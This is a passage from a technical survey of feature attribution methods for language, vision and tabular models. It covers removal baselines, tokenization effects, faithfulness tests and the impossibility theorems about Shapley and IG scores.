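Resampling fills the gap with words sampled from a language model's predictions and averages the explained model's outputs. The texts look natural, but this is conditional removal, so predictable words receive little credit. In "New York City", nearly every word sampled for the middle position would be "York", so the word would score close to zero even if the explained model couldn't identify the city without it.

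*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests of explanations depend on how the tester removes tokens, and that attribution methods should be compared only when tokens are removed in the same way. The attribution scores depend just as much on the removal method.

### "Not bad" with deletion and with masks

Take a model that rates how favourable a review is, from −1 to 1, and gives "not bad" a rating of 0.6. The other ratings in this table are invented, but they show what can happen:

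| Words present | Rating with deletion | Rating with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only "not" | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Only "bad" | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With deletion, the model reads only the word "bad" and gives it a harsh rating. With a mask in front of "bad", the hidden word could be "very" or "not", so the rating is milder. For "not", a mask makes the rating harsher. The word alone gives little sign of sentiment, but "not" followed by a mask looks like the start of "not good" or "not worth it".

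With deletion, the Shapley value of "not" is ½ × (−0.2 − 0) + ½ × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.6, and the value of "bad" is ½ × (−0.8 − 0) + ½ × (0.6 + 0.2) = 0. With masks, the same calculation gives 0.2 to "not" and 0.4 to "bad", so the more important word changes even though the model and the review are the same.

Removing one word at a time from the full review produces the same reversal. Deleting "not" lowers the score by 1.4 points and deleting "bad" lowers it by 0.8, whereas masking them lowers it by 1.0 and 1.2. The pair's interaction term is 1.6 in both columns, so the schemes differ only in the effect each word has without the other. The deletion scores are more useful for editing the review, while the mask scores show how much information each word gives a reader who can see that a word is missing.

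If the analyst treats "not bad" as a single feature, it scores 0.6 under either scheme. The only comparison left is between the whole phrase and nothing, and both schemes happen to give the same result for it here.

### Long names and short words

Suppose a model gives a certain answer only if the prompt contains both a composer's name and the word "piano". The tokenizer splits the name into k tokens, all of which must be present, and "piano" is one token. If the features are tokens, each of the k + 1 tokens scores 1/(k + 1), just as the job and the monthly repayments shared the loan bonus equally, so the name gets k/(k + 1) in total. If the features are words, the name and "piano" get 1/2 each.

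A four-token name therefore gets 4/5 of the credit and a one-token name gets 1/2, even though the model depends on both names in the same way. If an auditor added up token scores to find out how much a hiring model relies on applicants' names, the result would partly measure how common each name's spelling is. Comparisons between languages have the same problem, because many tokenizers cut English into fewer pieces than other languages.

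The error can also go in the opposite direction. If either the name or "piano" is enough for the answer, a name of k tokens gets a total of only 1/(k + 1) and "piano" gets k/(k + 1), so a four-token name gets 1/5. Both results follow from the earlier merging formula, because the interaction between the name and "piano" is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

The name's attribution depends on how many of its tokens the model needs, not how many it contains. If the first two of its four tokens are enough to identify the composer, and the model also needs "piano", the name gets 2/3.

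Adding the token scores afterwards can't correct any of this, because each score already contains the uneven split. To get word scores, the analyst has to remove all of a word's tokens together during the calculation, which also avoids running the model on half a name. Grouping doesn't help with IG, because it leaves the total unchanged.

### Tracing a whole response

A language model usually returns a passage of text, so someone also has to decide which number to explain. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, keep the response that the model actually gave and ask how likely the model was to produce it:

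F = Σₜ log p( yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ )

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is token number t of the response. Liang and colleagues calculate F for the original prompt, then replace all the prompt tokens they want to explain with end-of-sequence tokens and calculate it again. Their method, DeltaTrace, divides the difference among the replaced tokens. Tokens with positive scores support the response, and those with negative scores oppose it. In one of their examples, the text mentions both a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton, and the question is about "the author of the play". An explanation has to cover both the names and the phrase that selects one of them.

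DeltaTrace needs two runs of the model and one backward pass, however many tokens there are. The backward pass goes through the network one operation at a time. For an operation with a single input, DeltaTrace divides the change in output between the two runs by the change in input. For the earlier function that rises until x = 1 and then stays flat, the ratio between x = 0 and x = 2 is 1/2, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives the full rise of 1.

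Where an operation multiplies two quantities, both may have changed. DeltaTrace then uses

Δ(ab) = Δa · b̄ + ā · Δb

where Δ is the change between the two runs and a bar marks the average of the two. The part of the change that needs both a and b is split equally, just as Baseline Shapley would split it. Attention calls for such a rule because it multiplies weights by contents, and replacing a word changes both.

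The rule splits credit equally at each operation, not among all the tokens, so the scores depend on the order in which the network combines the tokens. Take a·b·c at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline. If a network multiplies a by b first, the rule gives 1/4 to a, 1/4 to b and 1/2 to c. If it multiplies b by c first, a gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. Both networks compute the same function, so Baseline Shapley and IG give every feature 1/3 in each.

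This dependence can help with tokenization. If a and b are the two tokens of a name, and the network combines them before adding c, the name gets 1/2 in total, as it would with word scores. If the network doesn't combine them in this order, the name gets 3/4. These scores therefore carry some information about how the model computes its output, but one can't extract it without knowing the order.

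Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. In most of the examples, the model must retrieve facts hidden in a long text or follow a chain of variable assignments. The rest are mathematics problems and questions that require combining facts. They mainly compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, a 2026 method by Pan and colleagues that first finds the parts of the model's written reasoning that matter to the answer, then traces those back towards the prompt in a few steps.

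The six retrieval tasks measured the share of relevant tokens that each method ranked in the top 10% of all tokens. DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace by 6 to 24 percentage points. When the model had to look up two items, for example, DeltaTrace found 67% of the relevant tokens and FlashTrace found 46%. With eight items, no method found more than 14%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, DeltaTrace found all the official supporting sentences in 85% of cases and FlashTrace in 75%, but an older method reached 88%.

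DeltaTrace also had the best results on 10 of the 13 tasks in a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures how fast the response becomes less likely. The test replaces the removed tokens with end-of-sequence tokens, as DeltaTrace does, so it can't show whether the ranking would be the same if words were removed another way. If end-of-sequence tokens do act as attention sinks, the method and the test are distorted in the same way.

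Adding up DeltaTrace's token scores gives a score for a sentence or a passage, and these totals still sum to the whole difference in F. But a passage's total isn't the effect of removing that passage alone. If two passages both state the answer, they may share the credit even though the model would do just as well with only one of them.

### Sentences, passages and reasoning steps

Sentences are often a better unit than tokens for someone checking an answer, because a sentence can state a fact. ContextCite (2024) splits the context into sentences and learns a linear model of how the response depends on which ones are present. Each sentence gets one weight, so the model cannot represent interactions between sentences.

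*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that sentences are too coarse a unit for attribution. For example, when a model recommends a medicine based on a medical database, a user may want separate evidence for "migraine frequency" and "liver toxicity", which a single cited sentence may not provide.

TokenShapley calculates Shapley values for context tokens without removing any text from the language model's input. It first stores every token of the context along with an embedding of the words before it. To explain a token in the response, it finds the stored entries whose preceding words are most similar to the question and the response so far. These entries vote for the tokens they contain, and more similar entries have more weight. The value function v(S) is 1 if the entries in S vote for the token that the model produced, and 0 otherwise. An exact algorithm can calculate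 the Shapley values for this kind of vote in time that grows only with the square of the number of tokens, so no sampling is needed.

Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11% to 23% over earlier methods on two tests of whether a method finds the right evidence. But the scores describe the vote rather than the language model. Suppose the context gives a drug's price as "40" in two places, and the model answers "40". If one vote is enough, each place gets a score of 1/2. The scores would be the same if the model had known the price from its training and ignored the context. This doesn't matter to a user who wants to verify the price, but it does to someone asking why the model gave that answer.

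*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses the model's attention weights to avoid most of the computation that repeatedly removing tokens requires. Attention weights show how much one position draws on another, but averaging them over all the attention heads gives unreliable attributions. The paper's method, AT2, instead learns how much to count each head from the measured effects of removing tokens. It performs about as well as methods that remove tokens many times for each explanation. In a question-answering task, using AT2 to cut less important parts of the context improved the answers. Because AT2 learns from removals, its attributions still depend on how the tokens were removed.

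When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many now do, we can remove a sentence and either keep the rest of the response fixed, as DeltaTrace does when it removes text from the prompt, or let the model rewrite everything after that point. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose a model reasons "The train leaves at 9 and takes two hours, so it arrives at 11", and then answers "11". If we remove the departure time from the prompt but keep the reasoning fixed, the final "11" stays almost certain because the reasoning still contains it. If the model rewrites its reasoning, it no longer has a departure time to work from.

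Liang and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring the reasoning and the answer together, since the fixed reasoning becomes much less likely without the departure time. But they still measure how likely one particular text is. If another sentence in the prompt gives the arrival time, removing the departure time may make the original reasoning unlikely without changing the answer. Testing whether the answer depends on a sentence requires sampling new continuations many times with and without it, and comparing how often each answer appears. For a sentence within the reasoning, the fair comparison is with other sentences the model might have written there, since deleting the sentence may leave a gap in the argument.

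### Words against images and video

When researchers measure whether a model relies more on text or images, the result depends on how they divide each into features.

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each word and each whole frame as one feature, because these are the smallest units that mean something to a person. They removed words by replacing them with a blank space and frames by setting them to zero. They compared the absolute Shapley values for the video, the question and the answer options using two measures. One adds up the values within each part, and the other averages them so that a part doesn't score higher just because it has more features. If the three parts mattered equally, each would have a share of 1/3.

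These are the video's shares for four of the models on EgoSchema, a set of questions about three-minute videos:

| Model | Frames | Video's share, summed | Video's share, averaged per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

VideoLLaMA3 relies on video about three times as much as FrozenBiLM does by the sums, but less than half as much by the averages. Pollard and Wray conclude that models underuse video and that individual frames count for much less than words.

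The second conclusion depends on using the frame as the unit. Suppose an analyst grouped VideoLLaMA3's 180 frames into 10 clips of 18. If the frames' effects added up and had the same sign within each clip, the summed share would stay at 0.30, but the averaged share would rise from 0.14 to about 0.75 because each clip would combine the scores of 18 frames. If the signs differed within a clip, the scores would partly cancel and the summed share would fall. This could well happen, because Pollard and Wray found that frames with almost identical content could get very different scores.

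Removing a whole part of the input at once avoids the problem. VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema fell from 70% to 44% without the video, to 64% without the question, and to 22% without the answer options. These numbers don't depend on how many frames the video has, and they are better evidence for the claim that the model picks among the options without much help from the question. They also show that this model relies a good deal on the video.

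Rankings that mix words with pieces of an image have a similar problem. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly counts two dogs in a photograph. Neither FlashTrace nor another earlier method placed any part of the photograph among its ten highest-scoring tokens. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question took up much of the list.

Yuan and colleagues correct this by treating the image and the text as two large features. They replace the image, the text or both with padding embeddings and record how far the log-probability of the response falls. Suppose it falls by 2 without the image, by 5 without the text and by 6 without either. The image's Shapley value is ½ × (2 + 6 − 5) = 1.5 and the text's is 4.5, so the image should have a quarter of the total. They scale all the image scores by the same factor so that the image gets this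 share. With their method, VTrace, seven pieces of the dog photograph reach the top ten.

This gives the image as a whole a share based on a definite comparison. The rank of a single piece still depends on how the software divides the image. If the image's share stays the same but is spread over four times as many pieces, each piece gets about a quarter of its former score, while the words keep theirs.

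### One set of questions under six kinds of removal

In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare several ways of removing features from the same inputs. They study models that give the usual answer instead of the one the picture shows, such as a model that calls bananas yellow when the photograph shows bananas of another colour. For each answer, they calculate a bias score from Shapley values. The score is high when the words of the question move the model towards the answer it would give without the picture, and low when the picture moves it away from that answer.

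They calculated the score for 100 questions about whether an object appears in a photograph, using six ways of removing parts of the photograph. To check how completely each way removes the image, they used it to remove the whole photograph and compared the model's output with its output when the prompt contains no image. The table gives the distance between these two outputs, which would be zero if they were identical.

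| Way of removing image parts | Distance from output without an image | Average bias score for wrong answers | Rank correlation with blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attention | 0.37 | 0.18 | – |
| Padding embedding | 1.45 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Average embedding | 1.38 | −0.15 | 0.95 |
| Black image | 2.72 | −0.15 | 0.99 |
| Grey image | 3.27 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

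Blocking attention gives results closest to those from leaving the image out. A black image gives much less similar results, which makes sense because the model still receives a picture, and "Is there a dog?" has a definite answer for a black picture. The check treats leaving the image out of the prompt as the correct form of removal, which is reasonable if the question is what the model would output without an image.

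The six methods rank the questions in nearly the same order, so a researcher could use any of them to find the most biased answers. The scores themselves vary more. With blocked attention, wrong answers have a positive score on average, which suggests bias from the text. With an average embedding or a black image, the average is negative, so a researcher who used zero as the threshold for bias would draw the opposite conclusion.

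The number of image regions made little difference to the order either. Dividing the photograph into from 12 to about 71 regions gave rank correlations of 0.987 to 0.991. Using the same rule for every question can change all the scores by a similar factor, which leaves their order intact.

*Jacobian Scopes* contains a smaller comparison of this kind for text. Its main test ranks attribution methods by how much damage results from replacing their top-ranked tokens with zero embeddings, and a second run uses padding tokens instead. In the second run, a version of the paper's own method came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and data set, so the choice between zero embeddings and padding tokens didn't determine which method won.

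These comparisons summarize which questions show the most bias and which method does best on average. They don't report whether the same word ranks first within a single prompt. Bias scores could correlate at 0.99 even with many reversals like the one in "not bad", because each score averages over all the words of a question and all the regions of a photograph.

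## Testing attributions against the model's behaviour

Several of the experiments so far compared attribution methods by removing the highest-scoring pixels, columns or tokens and measuring how far the model's output fell. These tests may not reliably identify the most accurate scores, or settle which baseline to use and how to remove features, because they require some of the same choices as the methods they compare.

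### Deletion and insertion

For a photograph, a deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores, from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, for example the first 1%, with a filler such as black or an average colour, and run the network again.
3. Continue down the ranking until only filler is left, recording the output for the original label each time.
4. Plot these outputs as a curve and measure the area under it. A small area means that the output fell early, so the network depended on the top-ranked pixels.

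An insertion test instead starts with an image made entirely of filler and restores the photograph's pixels, beginning with the highest-scoring ones. Here a large area under the curve is better, because it means the output rose early.

Both tests use only the order of the scores, so they don't show whether a low income lost an applicant 80 points or 8. Other tests also check the scores' sizes. For example, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) removes 100 random sets of features, each about 5% of the total, and measures how closely the fall in the model's output correlates with the sum of the removed features' scores.

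All of these tests need values to replace the removed pixels. These values are themselves a baseline, and can be any of the usual ones.

### Rankings that change with the filler

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) ran deletion tests on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 photographs. The tests were repeated with different fillers, including zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the filler, so a researcher could choose a filler that made a favoured method look good. Rankings were equally unstable on a vision transformer, which has a different architecture.

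The same problem arises in a linear model, where Picard and colleagues could work out the best order exactly. If the test replaces features with zeros, removing feature i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. The best order therefore starts with the largest wᵢxᵢ, which is how IG with a zero baseline ranks the features. If the test instead adds random noise to a feature, the average change depends on the weight wᵢ and not on the feature's value. Picard and colleagues conclude that replacing features with zeros favours IG, while adding noise favours the plain gradient, which in a linear model is the list of weights.

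The second result needs a correction. The noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises a feature by 1/2 on average. This increases the output if the weight is positive, and starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest deletion score. The gradient's order is best if the noise lowers the features instead. For example, the model 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 8 at the input (1, 5). IG with a zero baseline scores x₁ as 3 and x₂ as 5, so it removes x₂ first. The gradient is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so it removes x₁ first.

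| What the test does to a removed feature | Outputs if x₂ goes first (IG) | Outputs if x₁ goes first (gradient) | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | 3, then 0 | 5, then 0 | x₂ first |
| Lowers it by 1/2 on average | 7.5, then 6 | 6.5, then 6 | x₁ first |
| Raises it by 1/2 on average | 8.5, then 10 | 9.5, then 10 | x₂ first |

Even after the correction, the best ranking depends only on the weights when the test adds noise, but it also depends on the input when the test replaces values with zeros. No single ranking can therefore be best on both tests for every input.

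Across 11 fillers and 14,000 explanations, the insertion ranking of methods for ResNet50 changed much less than the deletion ranking. This stability may reflect how the network handles strange images more than the photograph being explained. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution inputs, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. An insertion test begins with pure filler, so it favours whichever method produces an image close to the training data in the fewest steps.

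The ranking of attribution methods still depends on the filler when we subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. Blücher and colleagues had proposed this difference as a more consistent measure after testing six methods. Picard and colleagues found the dependence when they tested 12 methods with ten fillers, some of which removed more information.

### When a method and its test share a baseline

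In a linear model, replacing feature i with the value bᵢ changes the output by exactly the feature's IG or Baseline Shapley score for the baseline b. A test that replaces features with zeros or averages therefore favours attributions that use the same values as their baseline, so using the result to choose a baseline would be circular.

The connection is looser in a nonlinear network, but it can still affect the results, and may have done so in the blurring experiment by Sturmfels and colleagues and in DeltaTrace's deletion test.

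*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes an even closer match between attribution method and test for language models. Value Zeroing, one of the methods it tests, scores features by setting them to zero and measuring the change in the prediction, so in theory it should rank first in any deletion or insertion test that measures the same change. The paper instead counts how often the predicted class flips, which weakens this advantage.

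One precaution is to choose a filler that none of the competing methods uses as a baseline. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* fills with the average colour of the training images because the standard versions of IG in its comparison use black. This prevents an exact match, but a method with an average baseline would have the advantage. Another precaution is to repeat the test with several fillers, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does. Its own method ranks features by optimising the insertion and deletion areas directly, which ties it to the test more closely than sharing a filler would. That makes sense for someone who wants exactly what the areas measure, but a high score then isn't independent evidence that the ranking is right.

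Filling gaps with realistic content from a generative model avoids strange images, but it may restore the feature the test removed. Picard and colleagues discuss a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the scene is snowy. The network's output then hardly changes, even though the network relies on the snow. Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network on altered images, which makes such images familiar to it, but the retrained network is different from the one being explained.

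Picard and colleagues prefer a filler made for each network. They found that ResNet50 confidently assigned labels to images made entirely of ordinary filler, so these images did not work as blank inputs. They therefore used an optimisation program to search for an image that brings all the activations in the second-to-last layer close to zero, so that only the fixed constants in the last layer affect the output. The program also keeps the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. These images differ greatly from one network to another. Compared with ordinary fillers, they removed more of the information the network uses while staying closer to the training data.

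This filler is better justified than black or grey, but using the same image as a baseline for IG would bring the circularity back. The better trade-off also does not show that the test now ranks attribution methods correctly. Checking that requires a network for which the correct ranking is already known.

### Networks with known relevant features

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built such a network by hand. Training a network on artificial images designed so that only certain objects matter would have been easier, but a trained network may not use everything its designers intended. In one of their examples, objects at the edge and in the centre of the image were both supposed to matter, but the network reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge.

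Their main network takes an image of coloured patches on a dark background and identifies the most common patch colour. It has 17 layers, and the researchers set all of its roughly 675,000 weights themselves. The first layers detect exact colours, and later layers count the pixels of each. Pixels of one colour raise the output for that colour and lower the outputs for the others, so the researchers know which pixels are relevant and the direction of their effect.

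They compared each method's scores with this list, using a measure that is high only if most of the credit goes to relevant pixels and most relevant pixels get credit. A method had to score at least 0.5 out of 1 to pass. IG failed with the usual black baseline, RGB (0, 0, 0), but passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), which looks almost the same to a person. Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in output, also failed with black and passed with the background colour.

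Zhang and colleagues conclude that future research should focus on finding correct baselines. The background colour is clearly a good choice for this network, but part of the improvement is automatic, because IG always gives zero to pixels that equal the baseline. The researchers also defined a pixel as relevant if adding it to the background or removing it changes the output. Their correct answer therefore already includes a comparison with the background, much as methods in the Lorenz-63 study scored better against references built with the same kind of formula. Researchers have no such definition of which pixels are relevant in a photograph of a whale in the sea.

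Two other methods failed in more specific ways. LIME's result depended on which program divided the image into regions, and it failed with one of the three. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often didn't show whether they raised or lowered the output.

Because the researchers knew which pixels were relevant, they could also check the tests. They built two versions of the network, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that reacts to them erratically, as trained networks often do. They ranked the attribution methods with each test and compared each ranking with the one based on the truly relevant pixels. One of the tests, Sensitivity-N, removes sets of a fixed number of features and compares the change in output with the sum of the removed features' scores.

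| Test | Rank correlation with the truth if the network ignores unfamiliar colours | Rank correlation if it reacts erratically |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When the model reacted erratically, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true ranking. This fits the finding that insertion scores for ResNet50 come mostly from off-distribution inputs. The deletion ranking was more accurate but still far from reliable.

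Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-built colour counter doesn't fully resemble a trained network, and they didn't study transformers. A method that fails this test can't be accurate for every network, but passing it gives little assurance that the method is accurate for any other network.

### The impossibility theorem

One can test attributions by asking what someone could correctly infer from them, rather than by comparing them with a list of relevant features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) studies questions about how a model behaves near one input. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise their score. An engineer may want to know whether small changes in a feature that ought to be irrelevant affect the output.

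The theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, though the proof needs linearity only for models that add up separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature's score then depends only on its own function:

score of feature i = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ over the baselines

IG and SHAP with marginal removal both satisfy this formula.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the question concerns only the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input, and at least some of the baselines lie outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any of the local behaviours in question with different behaviour further away. Piecewise linear functions and ordinary neural networks both meet this second condition.

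Suppose someone uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the output rises with income near the applicant's own income. Call the procedure's sensitivity the lowest probability of a correct "yes" over all models for which the answer is yes, and its specificity the lowest probability of a correct "no" over all the others. A person who ignores the scores and says "yes" with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no procedure based on the scores can do better:

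sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The proof constructs two models that have the same scores but behave in opposite ways near the input. Take an applicant who earns $60,000 and compare them with someone who earns $100,000 and is otherwise identical. Two lenders award points for income as follows, relative to what the applicant gets now:

| Income | Points at the first lender | Points at the second lender |
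|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $80,000 | +20 | −20 |
| $100,000 | +40 | +40 |

Between these incomes, the first lender adds one point for every extra $1,000. The second subtracts one point per $1,000 up to $80,000 and adds three points per $1,000 above that. IG and Baseline Shapley give income a score of −40 at both lenders, because the applicant gets 40 fewer points for income than the other person. But a $1,000 raise would increase the applicant's credit score at the first lender and lower it at the second.

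The same construction works for any score. We can choose any behaviour near the input, then change the function further away until its value at the baseline gives the desired difference. With many baselines, we adjust the function's average value over them instead. A procedure that uses only the score must answer "yes" with the same probability q for both lenders. It is then right with probability q for the first and 1 − q for the second, so its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q.

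This result limits what people can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at the same time, but completeness and linearity are compatible, and IG satisfies both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a conflict between requirements, showing that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Its argument depends on there being equally good models that rely on different features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues ask what people can learn from the scores about one particular model.

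### Experiments and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, with eight data sets and ten networks for each. Using SHAP or IG scores to infer a network's behaviour near an input worked about as well as random guessing. So the problem also occurs in trained networks, not just in functions designed to cause it.

Their alternative is to state the question precisely and then run the model on inputs chosen to answer it. The applicant's question takes only a few runs, with slightly higher incomes and everything else unchanged. If the question involves many features, one can sample nearby inputs at random. For example, if at least 5% of the small changes available to an applicant would lead to approval, 59 random samples have about a 95% chance of including one. IG can take up to 300 calls to the network, so testing the model directly doesn't necessarily require more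 computation.

Agreement among attribution methods cannot replace testing them against the model's behaviour. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that, for features inside a network, how closely the methods agreed with each other did not track how closely they agreed with the effects of interventions.

Direct queries have limits too, because someone has to decide which changes count as small and which are realistic. A query also answers only the question asked, and people often use attributions because they don't yet know what to ask. A list of scores can suggest features to investigate, even if it can't show what would happen when they change.

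### What the theorem leaves open

Bilodeau and colleagues note that the inequality describes the worst case. It guarantees that any procedure will fail on some pair of models, but not that such pairs are common. They also give an average-case result, though any average depends on which models one considers likely. A bank that requires its model never to lower a score when income rises, for example, rules out the second lender.

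Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out when such restrictions help. They start with every model that the user considers possible and that gives the observed prediction, then discard those that would have produced a different explanation. An explanation is informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of predictions on other, randomly chosen inputs. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones.

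Limits on how fast the output can change have a similar effect. Suppose the lenders guarantee that no one gains or loses more than one point per $1,000 of income. The second lender's rule breaks this guarantee. Under the guarantee, a score of −40 across a gap of $40,000 is possible only if the points rise by exactly one per $1,000 throughout, so the applicant knows what a small raise would do. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest publishing information about a model's stability along with its explanations.

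Günther and colleagues also show that dropping completeness and linearity doesn't guarantee informative attributions. *Prospector Heads* (2024) deliberately drops both because of the impossibility theorem. But the plain gradient, which isn't complete, is also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because it gives the slope at one point and the function can change direction right next to it. The gradient becomes informative when the function's slope and the rate at which that slope changes are both limited. Günther and colleagues therefore blame the attempt to explain arbitrarily complex functions one prediction at a time, rather than any particular algorithm.

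Others have tried to make the scores more local. *VARSHAP* (2025) traces the problem to SHAP replacing absent features with values from the whole data set, which makes the score depend on the model's behaviour in very different cases. It proposes basing scores on how much the output varies near the input. This suits an applicant interested in small changes, but it can't satisfy all the usual axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that a method can't both satisfy completeness with a distant baseline and give zero to every feature that has no effect near the input. For the one-feature function that rises until x = 1 and then stays flat, the feature has no local effect at x = 2, but completeness with a zero baseline requires a score of 1.

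The best reply to the theorem is that many users aren't asking about small changes. The score of −40 is the right answer for an applicant who asks about the gap between them and the person earning $100,000. It is misleading only if someone reads it as advice about earning another $1,000.

### Relevant features with a score of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their input values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

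One of their examples can be read as a lending rule. If an applicant has a steady job, the lender looks only at their repayment record and approves them if it is clean. If they have no job, the lender looks only at whether they have savings. The output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Huang and Marques-Silva treat all eight combinations of job, record and savings as equally likely and average over them to fill in absent features, which gives these Shapley values:

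| Applicant | Output | Job | Record | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, bad record, savings | 0 | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| Job, clean record, savings | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

The first applicant's job and bad record form the only minimal set of features that guarantees refusal. Savings are therefore irrelevant to this decision, but they still get a score of 1/8. For the second applicant, the job and the clean record guarantee approval, and so do the clean record and the savings. The job is relevant because it belongs to the first set, but its score is zero.

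Huang and Marques-Silva searched through functions with three and four yes-or-no features and found that such cases are not unusual. In some functions with four features, a relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one does not, so the irrelevant feature ranks above the relevant one. They also compared the SHAP software's estimates with exact Shapley values for 3,200 predictions, and the two feature rankings matched in only 113. This mismatch is a separate problem of computation, because the cases in the table use exact values.

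Their later article, *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives an example with numbers as outputs. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take part in. The prediction is always 1 for honours students. For other students, it is 4 or 7 if they study the arts, depending on whether they come from an urban household, and 0 if they study anything else. For an honours student of science from an urban household, only honours status is relevant to the prediction. But honours status has a Shapley value of 0, while the household has 1/12 and the field of study −1/2.

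They support their definition by pointing out that irrelevant features never appear in the smallest changes that would alter a prediction. The first loan applicant could get approval with a clean record, or by not having a job, since the lender would then look at their savings. Giving up the savings alone would not change the decision. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) uses the same comparison to answer critics who doubted that relevance was a fair standard. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the argument to models with real-valued inputs and outputs, so it doesn't depend on yes-or-no features.

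### Two meanings of importance

The lender uses savings for people without a job, so the score of 1/8 for savings doesn't violate the dummy axiom. The calculation includes such people when it averages over absent features. As with the two lenders who treat income differently, the score depends on what the model does in cases unlike the applicant's.

This can be a sensible answer if the question is how the rule treats the differences between two people. Suppose we compare the first applicant with someone who has no job, a bad record and no savings. Both are refused, and Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to savings, −1/2 to the job and 0 to the record. The lender would approve the second person if they had savings, but refuse them if they also had a job, because it would then look at their bad record instead. An applicant who wants to know what guaranteed the refusal needs the list of sufficient sets.

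The critics have moved towards a similar view. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the fault lies in the value functions people have used, not in Shapley values themselves. *The Explanation Game* (2025) accepts that Shapley values can be useful and proposes a new definition of SHAP scores.

In the college example, the original scores explain why the prediction of 1 is below the average prediction of about 1.4. If we instead set the output to 1 when the prediction stays the same and 0 when it changes, honours status gets a score of 1/2 and the other features get 0. This change isn't enough for the lending rule, whose output is already yes or no. Asking whether the first applicant is still refused only reverses the signs of the scores, so savings get −1/8.

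A stricter value function works in both examples. It sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. The first loan applicant's job and record then get 1/2 each, and savings get 0. The second applicant's record gets 2/3, and the job and savings get 1/6 each. Relevant features always score above zero, and irrelevant ones always score zero because adding them never turns a set that doesn't guarantee the prediction into one that does.

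It is often hard to tell whether a set of features is sufficient. Huang and Marques-Silva note that even deciding whether a single feature is relevant is NP-complete for one class of logical circuits, so a fast method that works for all of them is unlikely to exist. Sufficiency also has to hold for every combination of the remaining features, including impossible ones such as a licensed driver who is too young to drive. And if the prediction is an exact credit score, such as 520, nearly every feature the model uses would be relevant, because changing any of them would usually change the score. Avoiding this requires deciding how much the score can change before it counts as a different prediction.

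## Choosing variables that match the model's own computation

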